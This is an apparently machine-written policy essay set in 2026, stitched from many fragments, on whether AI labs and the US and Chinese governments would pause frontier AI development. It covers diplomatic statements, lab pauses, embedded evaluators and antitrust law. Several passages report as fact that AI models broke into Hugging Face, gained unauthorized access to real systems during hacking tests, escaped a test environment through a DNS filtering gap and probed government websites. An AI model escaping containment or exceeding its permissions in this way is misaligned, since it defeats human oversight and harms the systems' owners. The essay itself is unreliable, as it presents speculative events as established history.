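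Ding sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the top of the Chinese leadership, so his statements matter more than a spokesperson's. But in his comparison, good brakes allow the driver to go fast. Like the American lab employees 18 months later, he wanted the means to slow down, but he did not say when China would use them. Jack Clark of Anthropic used the same image in 2026, telling the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

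### Two answers in September 2026

In his September essay, Amodei asked for China's cooperation on a slowdown and for continued limits on its access to chips. Two days later, on September 14, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presented his remark as a response to calls for a slowdown by Amodei, Altman and Musk.

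A Chinese report suggests that Guo was objecting only to the description of China as a threat. According to 第一财经's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), a report by the Shanghai financial news outlet Yicai, the reporter had asked about American AI companies' claims that China's AI threatens the United States. The phrase that Xinhua translated as "fear-mongering" literally means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Guo didn't say in his answer whether AI should slow down.

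A reporter asked Guo about that the next day. He replied that AI's incredible speed made good regulation and stronger safeguards against losing control all the more important, but he did not say whether that speed was too high. He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

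Other parts of the Chinese state also expressed both hostility to Amodei and concern about AI. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, reported that the state-run Global Times had dismissed the essay in an editorial, and that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently written an article calling for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. On the day of Guo's first answer, Chinese authorities published the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), it covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, the same dangers that worried Amodei.

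Outside analysts have said more about Beijing's interests than its officials have. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as core to its sovereignty and has spent years closing the gap. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, saw more common ground between Amodei and Beijing than people assume. They could both be right, since Su was discussing who sets the terms of a pause, while Wagner was discussing what people fear. Neither speaks for the Chinese government, which might respond differently to an offer from the American government than to one from companies.

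### The incident channel

In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, published shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw a chance for narrower cooperation on its most dangerous risks. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little agreement of any kind.

The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both official texts, compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese State Council said "in November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed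 on the term "super intelligence", but the State Council's English text still calls the technology AI. These differences matter little in an agreement to talk, but in a treaty limiting the most capable models, a disagreement over what to call them could decide which models it covered.

If AI agents escaped from a test at a Chinese company and shut down an American hospital's computers, Chinese officials could use the channel to tell their American counterparts that it was an accident and explain how to stop the agents. American officials would then be less likely to treat the incident as an attack and retaliate. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

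The sentence that creates the channel doesn't define an incident, require either government to report one, give either side access to the other's labs, or limit training. China and the United States could both use the channel faithfully while developing AI as fast as they can. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded from the summit that neither government intends to slow down.

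Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Like Burnham's first guardrail, this arguably implies that development should stop if nobody can control the next model, but Xi did not say that.

China has agreed to a mutual limit on AI before. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize-winning student essay, calls the accord modest but treats it as a starting point for more cooperation. The accord included no inspections, and neither country was eager to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. A pause would be much harder to agree on because both countries want to build the models it would forbid.

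### What Mao Ning was asked, and what she answered

On December 8, two days after Amodei wrote that he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China agreed to such coordinated measures to slow AI development. The spokesperson Mao Ning began, "We have noted the relevant remarks" (translated from 第一财经, *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？*, 2026), and then gave an answer much like Guo's in September.

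| | Guo, September 15 | Mao, December 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject of the question** | American calls to slow AI, and China's view of the risks | A verifiable global pause that includes China |
| **Regulation** | Calibrate it | Judge its extent precisely |
| **Loss of control** | Strengthen safeguards promptly | Improve preventive measures promptly |
| **Where countries should decide** | The United Nations, as the main channel | The United Nations and other multilateral platforms |
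| **Slowing or pausing** | No position | No position |

Mao used stock language, so her answer is little evidence of what Beijing thought of Amodei's proposal. She did not repeat Guo's complaint about threat narratives, which is mildly encouraging. But Amodei runs a company, and even a government that wanted a pause would hardly accept one from him at a press conference. Beijing's view would be clearer if the American president asked Xi the same question, but Trump has rejected a slowdown and is unlikely to ask.

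Mao also said that China supports in-depth exchanges and practical cooperation on AI safety. 每经网's *外交部：人工智能的发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (2026), which carries the state broadcaster's version of her remarks, put the call for "true multilateralism" in its headline. This call amounts to a condition of China's own, since Beijing wants a framework that many countries broadly agree on, while Trump rejects global control of AI. Even if both governments wanted a pause, they would first have to agree on where to negotiate it. They could negotiate the terms between themselves and then take them to the United Nations, much as Washington and Moscow drafted most of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before other countries joined.

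### Scientists and labs

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to write joint statements. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on its 2023 letter, started the meetings later that year with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

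At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. One was that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They also wanted governments to register training runs above a certain size. In Venice that September, they called for research into ways of verifying safety claims, including those of other states.

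The red line on self-improvement would apply equally to both countries, and it concerns the danger that later led Amodei to call for a slowdown. But a lab could let AI do nearly all of its research without crossing the line, as long as a manager approved each step. The scientists can't bind the governments and developers they addressed, so their statements are appeals rather than offers. Registering large training runs would be a practical start on verification, because each country would need some way to count the other's largest runs to confirm that they had stopped.

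Yao and Zhang also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Their signatures suggest that Beijing tolerates prominent scientists publicly supporting a ban, but not that it supports one itself.

Some Chinese labs have committed in writing to stop. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, Zhipu AI signed the same safety commitments as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write a framework under which a developer would suspend development or deployment of a model that crosses a red line. Like Anthropic's old promise to pause, both commitments depend on how dangerous the model is, not on what American labs do.

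A conditional offer from the head of a Chinese lab would mean less than one from Altman or Amodei. Beijing treats AI as a national priority, and an executive who offered foreign companies a slowdown in Chinese research would be promising something the government controls. For the same reason, an executive who makes no offer may still be willing to slow down.

### The case against Anthropic, from Fudan

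In June 2026, five researchers at a Fudan University centre for AI governance in Shanghai examined Anthropic's call for the option of a coordinated pause. Their analysis is not government policy, although Fudan is a state university. They accurately described Anthropic's plan as conditional and collective, and noted that the company had expressed only "a vague willingness to participate", a complaint Trazzi also made in San Francisco.

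Their technical objection is that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Missile silos are visible, but a company can say it has slowed down while it keeps training in a private data centre. The researchers added that eight American technology companies had agreed in May to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where outsiders can see even less. They argued that models change within weeks or months, so several new generations would appear while governments negotiated. They also doubted that a pause could cover thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers.

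The last objection is the weakest, because few of those groups have enough chips to train a frontier model, and a treaty could at first leave out the ones that don't. The speed of change is a stronger objection to a treaty that names particular models than to one that limits the computing power used in a training run. Secret work by governments is a serious problem under either design, and equally so for Americans who worry about China.

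Fudan University also gives political reasons for distrust. Anthropic refuses to let its AI carry out mass surveillance of Americans, but that limit does not protect foreigners. The analysis cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. A week after Anthropic's proposal, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington can stop a lab's product almost overnight and used this power to keep foreigners out.

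The researchers conclude that no state is inclined to limit its own capabilities voluntarily. That may be true, but it leaves open whether China would accept limits that also applied to its rival. They mostly analyze Anthropic's motives and don't propose terms that China might accept.

### Would a pause leave China in second place?

A matched pause would preserve the American lead, and Amodei would also keep the export controls. When asked on December 3 about a report that Nvidia chips had reached China, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that China's position on the controls was "consistent" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2026*, 2026).

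Chinese leaders may also expect American AI development to slow down without a deal. García Herrero reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, and that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If Chinese leaders believe that voters and lenders will hold American labs back, they have less reason to give anything up for a pause.

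Distrust makes all of these problems worse. In the Townhall opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American who met Communist Party advisers and lab directors recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark doesn't show what the leadership thinks, but if Chinese leaders see arms control as something the losing side signs, they will suspect a trap in an American offer.

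Beijing also has good reasons to accept. If AI is about to speed up its own development, the leading country will probably benefit first, and a gap of months could become one that China can never close. A pause before that point would be worth more to China than to the United States. The latest Five-Year Plan emphasises putting AI to use, as The News International reported, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Much of that plan could continue during a pause in training new models, because factories could go on adopting existing ones. The Communist Party also has its own reasons to fear a technology nobody can control.

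An example with invented scores shows how these considerations combine. Suppose China scores 2 for staying in second place under a pause, 5 for catching up or overtaking in a race, and 1 for falling further behind. If it has a 40 percent chance of catching up, racing scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 on average, so China refuses the pause. If the race could also end in a disaster that scores 0 for everyone, the average for racing falls below 2 once the chance of disaster exceeds about 23 percent, and China should accept. A Chinese leadership that puts the chance at 5 percent would refuse.

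### Threatening China into a deal

If the United States can't persuade Beijing of the danger, it could try to make racing less attractive. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling", meaning restrictions on trade that China needs, to obtain a mutual slowdown.

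In the invented example, suppose the restrictions cut China's chance of catching up from 40 to 20 percent. Racing would then be worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, slightly less than the 2 for a pause, so China would do better by agreeing. Unlike an appeal to shared fear, this argument works even if Beijing thinks the danger is zero.

But China must believe that the restrictions will follow if it refuses and will not follow if it agrees. If China expects the United States to use a pause to tighten its chip controls anyway, second place under a pause might be worth only 1.5. China would then do better by racing, even with a 20 percent chance of catching up. The controls that Amodei would keep whatever China does are therefore a poor bargaining tool.

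China can also make threats. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two countries then agreed to a trade truce. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of trade disruption was already reshaping American chip controls. It also claimed that China did not want the chips Washington had agreed to sell. If so, threatening to withhold them would achieve little, and a broader trade threat would invite retaliation that would quickly hurt American companies. Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months at the September summit, so making that broader threat would require an American president to risk the truce.

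A threat of sanctions could also make a pause harder to keep. Chinese officials already accuse Americans of using warnings about AI to hold China back, and trade pressure would give them evidence. A government that agreed only to escape sanctions would have more reason to continue its research in secret, so its rival would need more intrusive inspections to be sure it had stopped. Chinese companies would look for other suppliers, which would weaken the threat year by year.

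Goldstein and Salib are right that permanent second place is a bad offer to China. Besides relaxing some chip controls, the United States could let China catch up before either country resumed development. Many in Washington would call that surrender. But if the United States combined pressure with rewards, Beijing would benefit from keeping the agreement and lose something by refusing it.

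## Whether any offer was ever tested

Beijing has never had to decide whether to match an American pause, because no American president has offered one. The lab heads' offers have come slightly closer to being tested. The scale below shows how close, using the example of Larkfield, the invented lab whose head said it would stop training bigger models if every major lab did the same.

| Degree | What has to happen | At Larkfield |
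|---|---|---|
| **Asked** | Somebody asks the speaker to make the offer firm | A reporter asks which labs count and how long Larkfield would stop |
| **Matched** | A rival publicly makes the same offer | Another lab says it would stop on the same terms |
| **Negotiated** | Talks on terms begin | The labs' lawyers meet to choose a start date and an inspector |
| **Due** | The rivals do what the offer required | Every other lab on the list stops, so Larkfield must stop too |

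Answering a reporter or welcoming a rival's statement commits a lab to almost nothing, so an insincere speaker can easily reach Matched. Talks are harder to fake because someone eventually proposes a date. A lab has to choose between keeping its promise and continuing its training run only once the offer's conditions are met.

By early December 2026, no public offer to pause if rivals did the same had been triggered. Bloomberg asked Hassabis about a conditional pause at Davos, and he left the terms of his offer open. Labs did stop some of their work in 2026, but for other reasons.

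### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided job by job what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards) for the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

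OpenAI had a second reason to stop. On August 7 it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level, and OpenAI had never paused any development over safety before. The halt therefore tested a promise that depended on how dangerous a model was, not on what Anthropic or Google did, and OpenAI at least partly kept it.

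Outsiders cannot check that the delay lasted two weeks, because OpenAI did not disclose exactly when it began, as Techzine's *OpenAI slows down AI development after ‘Hugging Face’ incident* pointed out. On August 26, the company was still holding back some work and the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It released Astra on September 3, 16 days after announcing the pause. On September 8, it revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize math problems, Axios reported. OpenAI therefore had a stronger model than Astra within weeks despite the halt, whether or not that model came from the run it had put on hold.

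The pause has ended, but OpenAI now monitors its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that this takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models themselves. Permanently using that much extra computing power might slow research more than a single two-week stop.

### Anthropic's pause that nobody saw

On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two labs as publicly diverging.

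On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the background. In three incidents reported on July 30, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests because a contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident on August 4. In response, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended those models' riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

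OpenAI and Anthropic were probably both holding back part of their training at the same time in August, while the public believed that only OpenAI was. In that case, a third lab that had promised to slow down if both of them did would not have known that its condition was partly met. Anthropic's August 14 statement that no model needed a full pause even suggested that it was not holding back, although the statement is compatible with suspending some training environments.

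Anthropic did not match OpenAI's halt as the scale defines matching, because each company was responding to its own incidents. Some people in the industry credited the employees' July letter. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote "Pacing the frontier success story?" and hoped that next time the labs would act before losing control of anything. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) saw a new kind of competition, in which each company tried to look more safety-conscious than the other without slowing so much that it lost customers.

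Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means taking as long as needed to meet reasonable safety standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Toner's approach may make each lab safer, but only Adler's would let labs make offers to one another, because a rival can't respond to a pause it learns about afterwards.

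In June Anthropic had said it expected to pause if others verifiably did, but OpenAI's halt did not oblige it to do so. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, which Lawfare quotes, begin with "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier". A partial halt by one American company, with no published start date, fell far short of that.

### Sacks tells the labs to go first

On September 13, David Sacks challenged the labs to slow down, a day after the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed Amodei's call to do so. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks thought product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than a system of government approvals.

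One advantage of liability over a conditional offer is that it gives a lab a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do, because the lab must pay for the harm its models cause. But the lab pays only after the harm, and can pay no more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion therefore has the same financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster as a $1 trillion one.

Sacks's challenge falls short of "Asked" on the scale because he wanted the labs to drop their condition, which amounted to requesting a different offer. Testing the conditional offer would have meant asking them to define the condition. Amodei had made any large slowdown depend on other companies and governments, so refusing Sacks would not have broken a promise. The challenge could only show how far the labs would go alone.

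Altman came closest to accepting. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. Addressing safety is a weaker step than slowing down, however, and he didn't specify a pace.

OpenAI paused training again on September 25, after another failure of its own. Five days earlier, an AI agent assigned to gather information had got around the limits on its test environment. It reached a public chatbot through a weakness in how the environment filtered DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numbers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers picked it up three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report by the newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today). OpenAI paused training,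 evaluation and tool use for its latest generation of models but left ChatGPT running. It also abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again as AI developed. Those terms leave the decision to OpenAI. They include no date, no outside judge and no request that Anthropic or Google do the same. OpenAI had now twice accepted a disadvantage that its rivals did not share, which is some evidence that it takes the danger seriously but little evidence of how it would respond to a rival's pause.

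### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic went further on November 30, in the essay that announced its 14-day wait. Amodei wrote that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which says that no incident prompted the delay. Incidents did prompt all the summer's pauses and OpenAI's in September.

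The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to safety projects. Separately, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) does not distinguish between these measures, but holding back a release mainly reduces sales, while limiting internal use also slows the research that the model could speed up.

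Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, if Chinese labs kept up their pace and Anthropic made no other progress, the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), although one day's price can move for many reasons.

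Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that Anthropic wanted other companies to delay too, and asked whether any would. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay the same day. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time. Proposing limits for everyone is different from postponing OpenAI's next training run by six weeks, and no rival had announced such a delay by early December, though a week is a short time to reschedule a training run.

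*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, assumes for the sake of argument that only a global pause can help, and asks whether a pause by Anthropic alone would make one more or less likely. One participant favours stopping, and argues that if a smart enough AI can solve alignment, whichever lab takes the lead will solve it, since no company wants to lose control of its own AI. If alignment is too hard for that, the participant argues, it doesn't matter which lab causes the disaster. This leaves out the cases in between, where a careful leader would solve alignment but a careless one might fail. Lawfare points out that every lab may believe it is the careful one, and so decide to keep going.

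In 2026 OpenAI quickly copied Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, but no lab is known to have delayed training because a rival did. The pauses were short and involved few labs, so a year-long pause might have a different effect.

### How far each episode got

| Episode | What the speaker offered | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis at Davos, January | To advocate a pause if everyone was willing | Asked |
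| OpenAI's summer halt | Nothing that depended on rivals | None |
| The September endorsements | Agreement that labs should slow down | Short of Matched, since nobody named terms |
| Sacks's challenge | Nothing; he asked the labs to act alone | None |
| OpenAI's September halt | Nothing that depended on rivals | None |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Nothing that depended on rivals | None |
| Amodei's post on a global pause, December | Support for a pause that included China | Short of Matched, since Beijing took no position |

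Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is the only one that a rival clearly matched, but Anthropic had made it unconditionally. No lab has announced talks with another about how far or how long to slow down. Six companies signed the White House Accord in late September, but it contains no commitment to slow down. Labs may have talked in private, and American antitrust law would give them a reason not to disclose it.

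### Did development slow down after September?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's call to slow down. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, by early December. These releases show that neither company stopped releasing better models. They are weaker evidence of how fast development was going, because a lab may have done much of the work on a November model before September 12.

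Evaluators from METR, who examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, Ortutay reported. At that speed, a complete six-week stop once a year would leave Anthropic making about 1.8 times as much progress as before (46 working weeks out of 52, times 2). The real slowdown would be smaller, since Anthropic has delayed only one stage of training. The delay may make the next model safer, but Anthropic would need much longer stops to return to its 2025 speed.

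OpenAI provided another measure on November 22, when it published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. A model's loss on a word is 1 bit if it gave the correct word a probability of one half, and 2 bits if it gave it one quarter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown.

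The figure is an average over a period that began long before September, so it does not prove that the September endorsements were empty. Very different histories can produce the same average. The invented examples below cover nine months before the endorsements and two months after, and a speed of 1 means the old rate of improvement.

| Invented history | Speed for nine months | Speed for two months | Average |
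|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI returns to its old speed | 8.3 | 1 | 7 |
| Nothing changes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| OpenAI speeds up | 6 | 11.5 | 7 |

A model finished in October may have begun training before September, so a decision to slow down would take time to appear in the record. OpenAI's summer pause mainly affected reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and would hardly change this measure. The record also covers only one company. To see whether labs had changed speed, an outsider would need the start date and computing power of each large training run from before and after September.

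The METR analysis makes it harder to believe that the labs were already slowing down on their own before their leaders called for it. It also makes a delay matter more, because when progress is seven times faster, a rival that keeps working for six weeks gains what would once have taken it most of a year, by this measure.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Someone with access to a lab's internal records could supply those dates and figures. Under Amodei's September proposal, evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR employees this kind of access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have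 less access or less freedom to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In September, Transluce had said publicly that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it. The choice of Transluce is encouraging, because a company that wanted compliant inspectors would probably have chosen another group.

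METR now has people in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two labs agreed to slow down together, METR could in principle tell each whether the other had done so. Its estimate of Anthropic's speed shows that an embedded evaluator can measure how fast a lab is moving, which a conditional offer depends on.

But neither arrangement was designed to verify such a deal. A lab is most likely to treat its training schedule as confidential, so the information a rival needs most could be the first to be cut from a report. A delay in publication would also give a lab that cheated time to build a lead, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a lead can be enough to make restraint collapse. The agreed scope might not even cover the start of new training runs. The two labs could get around the secrecy by asking METR a yes-or-no question whose answer would reveal little else, such as whether the other had begun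 any run above an agreed size that month. To check the whole American frontier, they would still need evaluators inside Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### The antitrust dispute

Asking METR that question would require competitors to reach an agreement, and agreements between competitors to produce less are usually illegal. On September 18, six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that now includes xAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

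The subscribers have to show an agreement, and similar behaviour is not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies that had all stayed out of one another's territory, because each might have decided to do so independently. The labs' conduct in 2026 also looks independent, because they stopped different work at different times and gave their own reasons. Their best defence therefore includes the fact that no lab took up another's offer.

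If the labs did make a deal, a court might not accept public safety as an antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs could reply that joint safety standards are often legal, and that a shared test is different from a shared limit on output. That argument would work better for Hassabis's benchmarks than for Amodei's "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

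Legal risk therefore grows with each degree on the scale. A chief executive who answers a reporter's question about a pause runs little risk. If a rival publicly accepts the same terms, a plaintiff can quote the acceptance. Talks add meetings and drafts to the evidence, and a joint stop completes the agreement.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could talk about safety. Altman thought OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, but the two were probably discussing different things. OpenAI can harden its own test environments or postpone its own training without permission, but it might need permission to agree with Anthropic on how long both would postpone training. Anthropic recognised this problem in its August 31 statement when it asked the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic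 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

*AI & Antitrust*, published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because an exemption for safety talks could shelter a deal to raise prices or keep out new competitors. But guidance would only partly protect the labs. The Department of Justice can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a plan, but their customers could still sue. Only Congress could reliably prevent those lawsuits, either by writing an exemption or by ordering every lab to slow down, in which case the labs would not need to agree.

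### Could the United States slow down alone?

An American law of that kind would still leave China free to continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on September 8 that America can't pause because China won't, according to Axios. *America First*, an essay written soon after the employees' July letter, questions whether it matters if China continues. It starts from two claims that American AI leaders often make, sometimes together: that China will overtake the United States if American labs slow down, and that Chinese labs advance largely by copying American models. If the second claim is true, the first is doubtful, because a slower American frontier would give Chinese labs less to copy. The United States could then slow the world's progress without a treaty.

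The essay acknowledges that its evidence is thin, mostly "a few interesting tweets". It says Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, borrows something from American models, but it also credits Chinese labs with techniques that American labs now use. It proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's abilities comes from American models.

An American lead lasts longer if more of Chinese progress depends on American progress. Suppose American labs are six months ahead, and a fixed share of Chinese progress slows down when American progress does. The lead then lasts for the time given by Amodei's rule, divided by the share of Chinese progress that does not depend on American progress.

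| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American models | Lead lasts if America stops | Lead lasts at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| One quarter | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 48 months |

If half of Chinese progress depends on American models, the United States could stop for a year before losing its lead. American labs could stop indefinitely, without any condition about China, only if all Chinese progress depended on their models. At any smaller share, slowing unilaterally gives the United States time to negotiate.

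The share would probably also change during a halt. Chinese labs could keep learning from existing American models for some months, then put more people into original research. Labs that had relied more on copying would have more to gain from that shift. If a government planned a two-year halt around a share of three quarters, the share could be lower after one year.

*America First* also suggests that labs could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. That would protect the American lead, since Chinese labs can't copy a model they have no access to. But the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and the self-improvement Amodei fears would also happen inside a lab. Slower releases would give society more time to prepare for each model, but they wouldn't reduce those dangers.
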